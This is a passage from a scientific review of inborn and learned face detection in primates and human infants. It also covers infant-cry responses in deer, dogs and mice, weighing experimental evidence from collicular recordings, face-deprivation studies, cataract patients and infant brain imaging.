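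The 222 neurons that responded to the pictures began responding after about 40 milliseconds, and some already distinguished between categories. By 60 milliseconds about half distinguished between categories, and almost all of those responded most strongly to faces. After 110 milliseconds nearly 80 per cent did, but by then their preferences were divided about equally among faces, fruit and manufactured objects. Yu and colleagues think the later preferences depend on signals from higher areas of the cortex.

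They also trained a computer program to tell from the neurons' activity which of two kinds of picture the monkey was seeing. It learned from half the pictures and was tested on the other half, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Distinction | Early accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and other things | 80% (at 60 milliseconds) | 92% (at 100 milliseconds) |
| Monkey faces and human faces | 69% (40–80 milliseconds) | 89% (90–130 milliseconds) |
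| Upright faces and inverted faces | 59% (40–80 milliseconds) | 67% (90–130 milliseconds) |

The first row is good evidence for a fast face detector in the adult colliculus. The last row only partly removes the weakness in the older recordings. The early signal contains little information about which way up a face is. The program's success does not show that the neurons respond more strongly to upright faces.

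The colliculus detects faces faster than the cortex does. *Face-related activity in superior colliculus and temporal cortex of primates* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compares collicular neurons with neurons in a face-selective area of temporal cortex, using the same pictures for both. When faces appeared off to one side, the typical collicular neuron took 42 milliseconds to show a preference for them, and the typical cortical neuron took 93. At 100 milliseconds, only 14 per cent of the cortical neurons preferred faces in that position, compared with 45 per cent in the colliculus. The colliculus could therefore detect a face at the edge of vision and turn the eyes towards it, so that the cortex could examine it in detail.

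Some collicular neurons also respond to facial expressions. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, found that expression affected 10 to 15 per cent of them at about 50 milliseconds, and that most of these responded best to threat or fear. *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus* (2026), a preprint by the same three researchers, reports an early response to threat and a delayed response to fear, in largely different neurons. If signals like these reached the amygdala, they could do more than direct eye movements, because they would carry information about whether a face is dangerous. But an adult monkey has had years to learn what a threatening face leads to, so these responses may be learned rather than inborn.

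### Silencing the path through the cortex

Yu and colleagues expected the early face signal to come directly from the eye. To test this, they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the LGN on the same side of the brain as the colliculus they were recording from. Muscimol does not affect fibres that pass through the injected area, so the direct path from the eye should have kept working. After the injection, the monkey failed to look at 90 per cent of targets in one region of its visual field, up from 13 per cent before. The researchers then showed pictures in that region.

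Their argument that the signal comes through V1 has four steps:

1. If direct signals from the eye were enough to produce the colliculus's response to faces, the response should survive when the LGN is silent.
2. It did not survive. In 114 neurons, responses to every kind of picture almost vanished, including the earliest part of the response, and no preference for faces remained. The response therefore depends on the LGN.
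3. The LGN has no known direct connection to the colliculus in primates, so its signals must pass through something else.
4. V1 is the likeliest intermediary, because it receives fast signals from the LGN and sends signals on to the colliculus.

To check whether V1 could supply enough information to detect faces, they simulated 7,712 of its neurons, each responding to light and dark bands of a particular width, angle and position. A classifier trained on the simulated neurons' output distinguished faces from other pictures about 80 per cent of the time, which matches the colliculus's early performance. A classifier trained on a similar simulation of the LGN did much worse. The result suggests that a crude face detector needs little more than the right weights on the signals from V1. The classifier learned its weights from labelled pictures, but a monkey's could be inborn or learned.

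### Blindsight and the Sprague effect

Mekhaiel, Corneil and Goodale (2024) replied to the macaque study with two objections. One is that people with blindsight seem to detect faces without V1. The other is that silencing the LGN might have suppressed the colliculus indirectly, through the Sprague effect. In this effect, a cat that loses its visual cortex on one side stops responding to things on the opposite side, but can regain some vision if a surgeon cuts the connection between its two colliculi. The cut seems to release the affected colliculus from inhibition. If similar inhibition occurred in the monkeys, signals could still have been arriving directly from the eye, but inhibition from the other side of the brain could have kept the neurons from responding.

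Katz and colleagues tested this and several other explanations for the missing responses:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons had become unable to fire | Record the bursts of activity that accompany eye movements | The bursts were largely unchanged, although visual responses had fallen by 98% |
| Direct signals reach only the top layers | Record at many depths | Responses disappeared at every depth |
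| The direct path does not respond to still pictures | Show moving, flickering and expanding patterns | No response to any of them |
| The opposite colliculus was inhibiting the neurons | Silence the opposite colliculus as well | Responses did not return |

They also silenced part of V1 itself. Collicular responses dropped by 95 per cent when the picture fell entirely within the resulting blind region, by 78 per cent in a session where it was partly inside, and by 11 per cent when it was almost entirely outside. These results support step 4 of the earlier argument, which previously rested on anatomy alone.

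The evidence against the Sprague effect is weaker, because it comes from two sessions with one monkey. The test may also have missed the source of the inhibition. In cats, destroying part of the substantia nigra on the opposite side also restores vision, which suggests that some of the inhibition comes from fibres that start there and only pass through the connection between the colliculi. Muscimol in the opposite colliculus would not block those fibres. Silencing the opposite substantia nigra along with the LGN would be a stricter test.

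Blindsight is easier to reconcile with the results. The monkeys lost V1 for only a few hours, whereas patients have usually had weeks or years in which other connections could strengthen. Monkeys with long-standing damage to V1 do have visual responses in the colliculus. Some signals also travel from the LGN to other cortical areas without passing through V1, so a patient could use the cortex to detect a face without V1. Recording from the same monkeys for months after damage to V1 would show whether responses in the colliculus return, and by what path.

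The findings of Katz and colleagues conflict with a 1979 experiment in which Schiller and colleagues blocked part of the LGN in anaesthetised monkeys and found that responses survived in the very top of the colliculus. Anaesthesia, different pictures or the position of the electrodes might explain the difference. Katz and colleagues also found that 15 of 115 neurons kept a response, over 90 per cent weaker than before, and they could not determine its source.

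To find out what the direct path contributes, they suggest switching off only the endings in the colliculus of the fibres from the eye, while the LGN and V1 keep working. If the preference for faces weakened, the direct path must help produce it, perhaps by making the neurons more responsive to V1. If nothing changed, adult monkeys could detect faces without the direct path. The evidence so far strongly favours a face detector in the adult colliculus that depends on V1.

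### Brain activity in the first days of life

The only recordings from human newborns come from outside the head. Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp, on babies one to four days old. They showed pictures at a regular rate and looked for brain activity that rose and fell at the same rate, a method called frequency tagging. This activity was clearly stronger for upright face-like patterns than for inverted ones. According to Buiatti's summary, *face processing in newborns*, the difference came mainly from a network on the right side of the brain that partly overlaps with the one adults use for faces.

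This is hard to reconcile with the claim that newborns rely on subcortical structures because their cortex is not ready. The babies' brains also responded more strongly to the upright pattern, which matches newborns' behaviour better than the recordings from the colliculus do. Kobylkov and Vallortigara add that the EEG showed no general preference for top-heavy patterns, although such a preference explains much of where newborns look.

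EEG can only roughly locate the source of a signal, and it is much less sensitive to structures as deep as the colliculus than to the cortex. A response in the cortex therefore does not mean that the cortex detected the face. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that the activity could have started below the cortex and spread upwards, and they suspect the same of the activity of face neurons in chicks. The babies had also seen faces for at least a day, so some of the response may be learned.

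*Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth* (2025) reports signs of learning even earlier. The researchers showed newborns one woman's face for a minute, then showed it again among new faces and chessboards. In the 11 babies with usable recordings, who were about five hours old on average, the EEG response to the familiar face differed from the response to new ones. The sample is very small, but if the result holds up, the brain starts learning about individual faces within hours of birth. *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* (Rekow, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier EEG evidence of face selectivity as mixed even in these older babies, especially when pictures appear only briefly.

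### What a detector needs in order to guide learning

To guide what a baby learns about faces, a detector has to work before the baby has learned about them. It matters less whether its signals bypass the cortex. A detector in the colliculus could get its input from V1 and still turn a baby's eyes towards its mother, as long as V1 and its connection to the colliculus worked well enough at birth.

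The path still affects how plausible the theory is. If the colliculus cannot respond to pictures without V1 even in newborns, then V1 must be doing more at birth than the theory's supporters assumed. Alternatively, newborns might use the direct path, which could later lose its influence. Katz and colleagues suggest that the direct path instead helps lay out the colliculus's map of the visual field during development, which it could do without carrying any information about faces.

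A detector that depends on V1 also depends more on experience, because seeing helps V1 mature. That would matter if the detector labeled faces for the cortex, since what the animal saw could change the labels. It matters less for orienting toward faces, which requires only rough accuracy.

None of the recordings from the colliculus shows that its preference for faces is inborn. The monkeys in Yu and colleagues' study were 13 to 16 years old, according to the paper's supplement. Krauzlis, the senior researcher, says in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024) that the circuit may drive the development of more advanced face recognition. The causation could equally run the other way. Monkeys gain a lot from noticing faces quickly, and years of doing so could have strengthened the connections from V1 that best distinguish faces from other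 objects.

Evidence from young animals is scarce. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that damage to the colliculus makes infant monkeys less social, but such damage could disrupt orienting to everything, not just faces. Vlad Ayzenberg, a neuroscientist who did not work on the macaque study, told The Transmitter that the same result in newborn monkeys "would settle this developmental debate" (*Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*).

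The test would need newborn monkeys that had never seen a face, and pictures that included inverted and scrambled faces. If the monkeys' collicular neurons already preferred upright faces, researchers could silence the LGN to find out whether the preference depended on the cortex from the start. If the neurons had no preference, the colliculus might still control the turn towards a face, but the detector would have to be somewhere else.

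## Monkeys and children deprived of faces early in life

Two laboratories have raised macaques for months without letting them see faces, then tested what they looked at, and reached opposite conclusions. Such experiments can show whether a preference for faces depends on having seen them, and what happens to the cortex without that experience.

### Monkeys raised by people in masks

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept ten infant Japanese macaques from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. Their caregivers wore masks. Sugita then showed the monkeys photographs, and reports that they preferred both human and monkey faces to other things. He also reports that they could distinguish individuals of both species when he paired a face they had just seen with a new one.

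Sugita then let each monkey see the faces of only one species for a month. This experience narrowed the monkeys' initially broad ability to tell faces apart. They soon distinguished only between faces of the species they had seen, and had great difficulty regaining the ability with the other.

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three rhesus macaques in a similar way. Staff in welders' masks handled the infants and played with them several times a day. Each cage had toys and a furry surrogate mother that moved when the infant did. The infants could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain but not see them. Four control monkeys grew up among other monkeys.

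The researchers scanned all seven with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood supply. They were looking for face patches, small regions of temporal cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. By the age of 200 days, the control monkeys had four or five each, in about the same places. The deprived monkeys responded only weakly and inconsistently to faces. Once the researchers excluded the parts of temporal cortex that responded more to objects, a deprived monkey's responses to faces in one session did not predict its responses in the next (average correlation 0.02, compared with 0.72 in the controls).

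The damage was specific to faces. The deprived monkeys developed regions that preferred hands, bodies and scenes, in the usual places. Their hand regions were larger than the controls', averaging 311 cubic millimetres compared with 202. The monkeys later joined social groups without trouble, but *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review from the same laboratory, reports that their face regions never reached normal strength, even after they had seen faces.

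Arcaro and colleagues also tracked the monkeys' gaze as they looked freely at photographs. In the 19 pictures that clearly showed both faces and hands, every control monkey looked more at the faces and every deprived monkey looked more at the hands. The researchers concluded that monkeys learn to look at faces.

### Why the results might differ

| | Sugita | Arcaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Japanese macaque | Rhesus macaque |
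| Monkeys raised without faces | 10 | 3 |
| Age when first shown faces | 6 to 24 months | From 3 months |
| Main comparison | Faces and objects | Faces and hands |
| Reported preference | Faces | Hands |

The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. According to Arcaro and colleagues, Sugita's deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They say the same of the monkeys' ability to tell faces apart. If so, Sugita's experiment is weak evidence for an inborn preference rather than evidence against one, because a small preference could easily miss significance with ten animals.

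The gaze test of Arcaro and colleagues also has a weakness, because it compared faces with hands. People had fed these monkeys by hand and played with them every day, so the monkeys had good reason to watch hands. The result shows that this learned interest was stronger than any inborn interest in faces, but it doesn't rule out an inborn interest. A fairer test would compare faces with objects that meant nothing to the monkeys.

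Sgadò and colleagues raise the possibility that the two species also differ, but they cite a study in which three-week-old rhesus macaques raised without faces seemed to have a coarse inborn idea of a face. This suggests that the monkeys' age matters more than their species. *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* also found that preferences change with age. Infants preferred faces of their own species from birth, but later preferred those of other species.

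An inborn preference might disappear if the animal has no faces to use it on. Arcaro and colleagues' deprived monkeys saw no faces until they were 90 days old. Vision scientists often equate a week of a macaque's visual development with a month of a human baby's, which would make these monkeys comparable to one-year-old children. On Morton and Johnson's theory, Conspec would no longer guide the gaze at that age, so a monkey that had never seen a face should have neither an active inborn preference nor a learned one. The gaze result fits this prediction. Sugita's result is harder to explain this way, because his monkeys were older and apparently still preferred faces.

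Arcaro and colleagues object that a predisposition that is lost without exposure to faces is "difficult to distinguish from learned behavior". That is true at three months, but testing younger animals can distinguish the two. If monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at three weeks but not at three months, they must have lost a preference that they did not learn from seeing faces.

The evidence suggests that the missing face patches never formed, rather than forming before birth and then withering. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) scanned normally reared macaques from the age of one month and found that face patches emerged gradually over the first year. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that fMRI could miss face-selective neurons if they are few and scattered. They also point out that an inborn detector could lie beneath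 the cortex, where the absence of face patches would not affect it.

The control monkeys looked at faces long before they had face patches. Kobylkov and Vallortigara see this as indirect evidence for a separate inborn detector that starts working first. Arcaro and colleagues think the monkeys had already learned that faces were worth watching. Both explanations are possible, and in both, looking at faces comes before the face patches and could help to produce them.

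### Children born with cataracts

Some babies are born with dense cataracts in both eyes, which let in light but blur out all visual patterns, including faces. Surgeons can remove the clouded lenses, and the babies then see through contact lenses.

In *Early visual experience and face processing* (2001), Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues tested 14 patients who had no patterned vision from birth until they were two to six months old. More than nine years after treatment, the patients were as good as other people at telling apart faces whose eyes or mouths had different shapes, but they did much worse when the faces differed only in the spacing of their features. *The effect of early visual deprivation on the development of face processing* (Geldart, Mondloch and colleagues, 2002) and *The effect of early visual deprivation on the development of face detection* (Mondloch, Segalowitz and colleagues,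 2013) tested other abilities.

| Ability | Years after treatment |
|---|---|
| Detecting that a picture contains a face | Normal |
| Noticing differently shaped features | Normal |
| Reading expressions, lips and direction of gaze | Normal |
| Noticing different spacing between features | Impaired |
| Recognising a face from a new angle | Impaired |

The abilities that recover are enough to find a face and follow what it is doing, but some that help people recognise individuals do not recover. A few months without patterned vision, even at an age when babies see very little detail, can therefore limit face recognition for life. Early experience seems to prepare the cortex for learning that happens much later.

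Which eye has the cataract also matters. In young babies, each eye sends signals mainly to the opposite side of the brain. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues reported in 2003 that people born with a cataract in only the left eye later had trouble with the spacing of facial features, but those born with one in only the right eye did not. The right side of the brain therefore seems to need early visual input to become expert at faces.

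Treated babies can also show whether an unused preference disappears. In *Infant face preferences after binocular visual deprivation* (2013), Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues tested seven babies, some more than 12 weeks old, within an hour of their first clear sight. Like newborns, they preferred three squares arranged as a face to the same squares upside down. Babies of the same age with normal sight did not. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that visual experience ends the newborn preference, which can otherwise last for months.

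This might also explain the monkeys that ignored faces. They had seen everything except faces, so their cortex could have taken over their gaze and directed it to things they had learned about, such as hands. The babies with cataracts hadn't learned about anything by sight, so the inborn preference may still have controlled their gaze.

### Face areas in the cortex of young babies

In human adults, several areas of cortex respond more to faces than to anything else. The best known is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe. In *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used fMRI to find out how early this selectivity appears. They got usable data from 65 babies aged 2.6 to 9.6 months, who watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes while awake and, where possible, swaddled. Only 33 kept still long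 enough to be included in the main analysis.

For each baby, the researchers used part of the recording to find the spots in an area that responded most to faces, then measured those spots' responses in the rest of the recording. This prevents random noise from being mistaken for selectivity. They called an area face-selective only if it responded more to faces than to each of the other three categories.

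In babies of about two to five months, the fusiform area passed this test, as did the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to moving faces and voices in adults. The occipital face area, which processes facial features at an earlier stage, did not. The paper also reports that the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is face-selective at this age, but the evidence is weaker. In the main analysis, the difference between faces and objects was not significant (p = .08, one-tailed). It became significant when the researchers gave more weight to babies with more data.

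Rekow and colleagues used EEG and frequency tagging to look for face selectivity in 46 babies. The babies saw six pictures a second, and every sixth picture was a face, so brain activity that repeated once a second had to reflect some difference between the faces and the other pictures. The younger half of the babies, aged 57 to 149 days, showed no such response to a standard set of photographs but did respond to a new set with larger, brighter subjects and plainer backgrounds. Earlier studies may therefore have missed face selectivity by using pictures that young babies could not see well.

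The faces in the new set were larger and brighter than those in the old set, so the babies might have been responding to something simpler than a face. Rekow and colleagues tested this in adults by scrambling the pictures, which almost eliminated the response, but they did not show scrambled pictures to the babies.

Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 130 two-month-olds as they looked at pictures from 12 categories, and could tell from the babies' brain activity which category they were seeing. Nature Asia's *Infants can visually categorize objects at two months* (2026) gives animals, objects and trees as example categories and does not mention human faces. The study is therefore evidence that babies' visual cortex is generally well organised at two months, but it adds little about face areas. It makes early selectivity for faces less remarkable, since two-month-olds seem to distinguish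 many other kinds of things.

By two months, a baby has had plenty of time to learn about faces. A baby awake for eight hours a day would have had faces in view for roughly 100 hours by then, at the rate head-mounted cameras recorded in three-month-olds.

Human babies seem to develop face areas sooner than macaques, which is odd because macaques mature faster. The methods may explain the difference. The babies watched films of moving faces, while the monkeys saw still pictures. The monkey studies also looked for distinct patches in each animal, a harder test than averaging the most responsive spots over a group of babies.

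### A map that happens to suit faces

Any explanation of how face areas form has to account for why they appear in much the same place in everyone's brain. An inborn detector that turns a baby's eyes towards faces does not explain why the cortex learns about faces in that place.

Arcaro and colleagues think the answer is a general map of the visual field, which their laboratory found throughout the visual system of newborn macaques. In such a map, neighbouring bits of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of what the eyes see. Some parts of temporal cortex respond mainly to the centre of gaze and others mainly to the edges. Their explanation has four steps:

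1. The infant looks straight at faces, so faces usually fall on the centre of its gaze.
2. Faces therefore activate the parts of the map that represent the centre.
3. Activity strengthens connections, so neurons there become better at responding to faces.
4. Neurons with similar preferences compete with others for space and end up clustered together, forming a face patch.

Scenes fill the whole visual field, so the same process should produce scene patches in parts of the map that represent its edges. In the scans, face patches tended to lie in central parts of the map and scene patches in outer ones. The deprived monkeys had normal maps and normal scene patches, and lacked only the patches for things they had not seen. The same laboratory has trained monkeys to recognise artificial symbols, and found that they developed patches for those symbols. Evolution cannot have prepared a monkey's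 cortex for symbols, so patches can form without an inborn template for what they respond to.

A study of human babies fits this account fairly well. Scientific American's *Born Ready* reports that Frederik Kamps, Daniel Dilks and colleagues scanned 30 sleeping babies aged 6 to 57 days. The areas that later specialise in faces already had closely synchronised activity and were strongly connected to the part of primary visual cortex that represents the centre of gaze. The areas for scenes were connected more strongly to the part that represents the edges of the visual field.

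The map does not explain why infants look at faces. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that infants are attracted to movement and simple visual features, and learn to look at faces because good things come from people. Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe favour a social explanation. In a published reply to them, Livingstone, who led the laboratory, supports the idea that subcortical processes drive early looking at faces but rejects "an actual face template". The disagreement with Morton and Johnson is therefore narrower than it seems, since a top-heavy bias could have the same effect as a crude template.

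Kobylkov and Vallortigara ask why the central parts of the map suit faces so well, unless evolution shaped them for that purpose. Evolution could easily have shaped them for other purposes, since animals also need sharp central vision for many other things, such as finding food. Findings in people blind from birth are harder to explain. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that their fusiform cortex responds selectively to faces when they explore 3D-printed models by touch. They have never seen a face in central vision, so something else must have led their brains to use that region for faces.

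Experience of faces may be necessary even if seeing them is not, which would reconcile this result with the seemingly contradictory finding that monkeys need to see faces. Blind people grow up touching faces and talking to people, whereas the deprived monkeys had almost no experience of other animals' faces through any sense.

### Social reward before face expertise

*Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, 2018) proposes that babies look at faces because they enjoy interacting with people, and that the cortex becomes expert in faces as a result. Most accounts assume instead that babies first look at faces, then become good at recognising them, and so become able to take part in social life.

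Suppose a baby coos and its father smiles and coos back. The baby finds this rewarding because the response is pleasant and depends on what the baby did. Its medial prefrontal cortex, which responds to social events that concern the baby itself, becomes active. The baby learns that such exchanges usually involve a face, so it looks for faces to have more of these exchanges. This gives the fusiform area faces to learn from. The prefrontal cortex may also influence the fusiform area directly, through connections between them.

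This gives reward a much larger role than it has in Morton and Johnson's theory, where the detector only has to turn the baby's head. It also changes what the inborn detector has to pick up. A face could start out with no value, as long as the baby can tell when something is responding to the baby in a pleasant way, perhaps from the timing of sounds and touches after its own actions. That detector would be crude too, since a mobile that jiggles whenever the baby kicks would presumably set it off. The baby would probably still learn to prefer a parent, who responds to almost everything it does, over a mobile that responds in only one way.

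The deprived monkeys fit the social account well. The people who fed and played with them hid their faces but not their hands, and the monkeys came to look at hands. An inborn face detector is compatible with this result but does not predict it. The map account predicts it only if reward also determines where infants look, which Arcaro and colleagues accept. The social and map accounts could therefore be combined, with social reward explaining what the infant looks at and the map explaining where in the cortex the resulting expertise forms.

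Social reward may also explain why adults rely more on the right side of the brain for faces. Jiménez-Sánchez, Thye and Richardson (2026), in *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions*, point out that a visual map should produce equal face areas on both sides. If the fusiform area's connections to social regions are stronger on the right, that side would have an advantage, much as connections to language areas seem to put the brain's reading area on the left. But Kosakowski and colleagues found no difference between the two sides in babies' responses to faces, so any advantage must develop later.

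The timing of prefrontal activity gives the account some support. The medial prefrontal cortex seems to respond selectively to faces at about the same age as the fusiform area, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that the EEG study of newborns located part of the response to face-like patterns in this region. But the account requires social responses to come before face expertise, and finding both at two months does not show which came first.

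Social reward cannot explain why babies follow a drawn face within an hour of birth. They have had almost no time to learn that faces are rewarding, and three black squares do not respond to them. The social-reward account must therefore either include an inborn bias to explain the first looks or treat those looks as unimportant for what follows. Powell and colleagues do not claim that the explanations exclude one another. An inborn detector could direct the baby's gaze to its mother's face, and the pleasure of interacting with her could keep it looking after the detector's influence had faded.

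Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested the social and inborn-detector accounts in 117 children aged 3 to 12, using scans made while they watched a silent animated film. They defined the maturity of each child's fusiform area as how closely its activity followed the average adult pattern. If social regions drive the development of the fusiform area, children with more mature fusiform responses should have stronger connections between that area and the medial prefrontal cortex. If an inborn template in the amygdala drives it, those children should instead have stronger connections between the fusiform area and the amygdala.

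The planned statistical models did not work properly, so the researchers used simpler ones and found no significant link between the maturity of the right fusiform area and its connection with either region. In an unplanned test of the right prefrontal cortex alone, they found a weak link (p = .045). In another unplanned analysis, they found that the fusiform area and the superior temporal sulcus tended to mature together (p = .008).

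This result slightly supports the social account and is hardly any evidence against an inborn detector. A template that guided a newborn's eyes might leave no trace in the amygdala's connections years later, and Morton and Johnson's theory relies more on the superior colliculus, which the study did not examine. A direct test would show infants two kinds of unfamiliar object for equal times, with only one kind responding to the infants' actions. If social reward shapes the cortex, infants should look more at the responsive kind when given the choice and develop stronger cortical selectivity for it.

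### Newborn differences and later interest in faces

The deprivation studies show that the cortex needs experience of faces, but they don't show that an inborn bias helps provide that experience. Researchers have looked for a link by measuring newborns and following them as they grow.

Chawarska, Vernetti and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Connectivity in the Social Perception Pathway at Birth*, measured how closely activity in neighbouring areas along the superior temporal sulcus rose and fell together in resting newborns. At four months, 37 of the babies watched videos of a person talking, surrounded by toys. Babies whose activity had been more closely synchronised on the right side spent more of their time looking at the person's face (r = 0.456, p = .006). The correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in face-looking between babies, but with so few babies the true figure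 could be much smaller or larger.

The paper's title refers to connectivity "at birth", but these babies were about four weeks old on average when scanned and had already seen many faces. Babies who already looked at faces more might have developed stronger connections as a result, and then kept looking at faces more. The scans also measured connections within the cortex, so they don't show whether a detector beneath it was working.

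The corresponding correlations for the left side and for the pathway through the fusiform area were not significant. Chawarska and colleagues take this as a sign that the social pathway on the right side is special. But one of these correlations was 0.21, and with 37 babies the difference between 0.21 and 0.456 could easily be due to chance.

The babies who looked more at the face at four months had fewer parent-reported social difficulties at 18 months (r = −0.358). However, the early brain measurements did not significantly predict those difficulties directly. The two moderate correlations linking them through face-looking do not establish that early brain differences affect later social difficulties.

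Lemche describes a study by Di Giorgio and colleagues of newborns with a family history of autism. These babies preferred inverted faces, rather than the face-like patterns newborns usually prefer, and movement that did not look like an animal's. If you picked one of these babies and one from the comparison group at random, you could use these preferences together to tell which was which 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

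A weak detector might contribute to the social difficulties of autism by depriving babies of experience with faces. But the study looked at babies with autistic relatives, and many such babies never become autistic. Even if the babies with the weakest preferences were the ones who later became autistic, the same genes could have affected both the detector and later social development, in which case a weak detector would be an early sign of autism but not a cause of it.

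To test whether the early bias matters, researchers would have to change it without otherwise changing the animal's experience of other animals. The deprivation studies instead removed faces and left any inborn bias intact. If infants without the bias grew up among attentive parents and still developed normal expertise with faces, the bias would be unnecessary in ordinary conditions. It might still matter for infants who see their parents less often.

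## Responses to the cries of infants

A newborn's bias towards faces only has to make the baby look at its mother, but a hungry baby's cry has to make her come and feed it. Cries therefore show how a detected signal can lead to action. They also raise the question of whether the listener wants to help the infant or just to stop the noise.

### The sound of a cry

Infants cry by pushing air past their vocal folds, which open and close hundreds of times a second. Listeners hear this rate, the fundamental frequency, as pitch. In the recordings used for *Effect of pitch range on dogs’ response to conspecific vs. heterospecific distress* (Root-Gutteridge, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), human two-month-olds cried at about 450 hertz (cycles per second) and nine-week-old puppies at about 950. The pitch usually changes in a simple way, such as a steady rise or fall, perhaps because infants have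 little control over their vocal folds. When infants cry hard, the folds vibrate irregularly, which makes the sound rough. Cries also have a rhythm of bursts and gaps.

These features are similar in many mammals, apart from pitch, which varies a lot between species. To find out which matter, researchers change one and play the result through a hidden speaker. Software can stretch the gaps between bursts, or raise the pitch of a cry without altering the resonances of the throat and mouth. If an animal stops responding when only the pitch has changed, it must be using pitch to decide whether to respond.

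### Deer that approach a crying seal

In experiments published in 2014, Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede played the distress calls of young mammals to deer mothers on a large cattle ranch in Alberta. Some of the calls came from baby fur seals, which deer on the Canadian prairie have no opportunity to hear. According to Science News' *Mama deer respond to the cries of human babies*, a researcher crawled through the vegetation, put a speaker 100 to 200 metres upwind of a mule deer mother, and retreated. Observers with binoculars watched from at least half a kilometre away. If a call was too high or too low for a mule deer fawn, the researchers played it once at its natural pitch and once shifted into the fawns' range.

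Deer mothers came within 10 metres of a speaker playing the cries of infant fur seals and marmots, and within 25 metres for infant sea lions, bats and humans, when the pitch was in the range of newborn deer calls. They did not approach for marmot cries at their natural pitch, a meadowlark's song or sounds associated with predators. White-tailed deer also approached calls in the newborn deer range. Lingle argues in the University of Winnipeg's *Deer mothers are sensitive to infant cries* that people credit their sympathy for other species' young to superior human abilities, when it may come from traits common among mammals.

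The experiment shows that the deer's detector is crude, but not that it is inborn. These deer were mothers, so they might have learned from their own fawns that a cry of a certain pitch means trouble, and then responded to any similar sound. Testing females that had never heard a fawn would show whether the response is inborn or learned.

A crude detector makes sense here because the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. A mother who answers the wrong infant wastes a walk, while one who ignores her own may lose it. Let p be the probability that the cry comes from her own young, L the cost of losing it, and C the cost of a wasted trip. She should go if

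p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L)

If losing a fawn is 99 times as bad as making a wasted trip, a mother deer should go to a crying fawn whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that it is hers. The psychologist David Reby makes the same argument without the numbers in Scientific American's *Crying Baby Mammals All Sound the Same to Mama*, adding that if a predator is involved, a parent has no time to check whether the infant is its own.

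Some animals do seem to take account of p. *Vocal mother-offspring communication in guinea pigs* reports that mothers with large litters stopped nursing to approach a speaker playing pup calls, whereas mothers with small litters mostly stayed put. A mother with two pups at her side can tell that neither is calling from across the room. But the same paper mentions that deer have approached a speaker aggressively even with their own fawn beside them, so animals do not always use this information.

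Dogs also respond according to pitch. Root-Gutteridge and colleagues hid a speaker in a covered basket five metres from each of 25 pet dogs. Each dog heard cries from a human baby and a puppy, played both at their natural pitch and at the other species' pitch. The researchers scored the response from 0 (no visible reaction) to 4 (approaching and investigating the basket). Cries at a puppy's pitch scored 2.48 on average and cries at a baby's pitch 1.99 (p = .042), but the species that produced the cry made no significant difference. Whether a baby was crying from a vaccination or from being put in a bath also made no difference.

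A score of 2 means that the dog turned its head quickly and shifted its posture but stayed where it was, so the typical dog paid attention but did not try to help. Females responded more strongly than males (2.60 against 1.87), perhaps because male dogs do less to care for puppies. *Female cats, but not males, adjust responsiveness to arousal* reports a related difference in cats, with only females adjusting their response to how agitated a kitten sounded.

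### Mice that learn to fetch pups

A mouse pup outside its nest makes ultrasonic calls, and its mother carries it back. Females that have never had pups usually leave it there, but they learn to fetch pups within days if they live with a mother and her litter. Researchers can therefore compare females that differ in experience without the effects of pregnancy.

In *Innate and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for maternal behavior*, Schiavo and colleagues (2020) tested how such females respond to the rhythm of the calls. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where they worked, they first measured typical calls, then sped up or slowed down recordings until the rhythm fell outside the normal range.

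| Females | Calls | Pups fetched |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | Typical | About 33% |
| Experienced | Typical | More than 80% |
| Experienced, with oxytocin blocked | Typical | As little as 40% |
| Experienced, but new to the altered calls | Altered | 14% |
| After learning the altered calls | Altered | Up to 75% |

A fetching rate of 33 per cent is poor support for the claim in NYU Langone's announcement that even inexperienced females instinctively hurry to fetch crying pups. The inborn contribution seems to be a narrow sensitivity in the auditory cortex. According to a summary in a conference abstract by Miehl (2022), the excitatory neurons of inexperienced mice, which make other neurons fire, respond mainly to one particular gap between calls, while their inhibitory neurons, which hold others back, respond to a much wider range of gaps. After the mice have lived with pups, both kinds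 of neuron respond to the same range, and the mice fetch pups reliably.

Even the narrow sensitivity may not be entirely inborn, because every adult mouse grew up among calling littermates. Pups may have learned little from these calls, since they hear very little for roughly their first ten days, when they call most, but the experiment did not rule out such learning.

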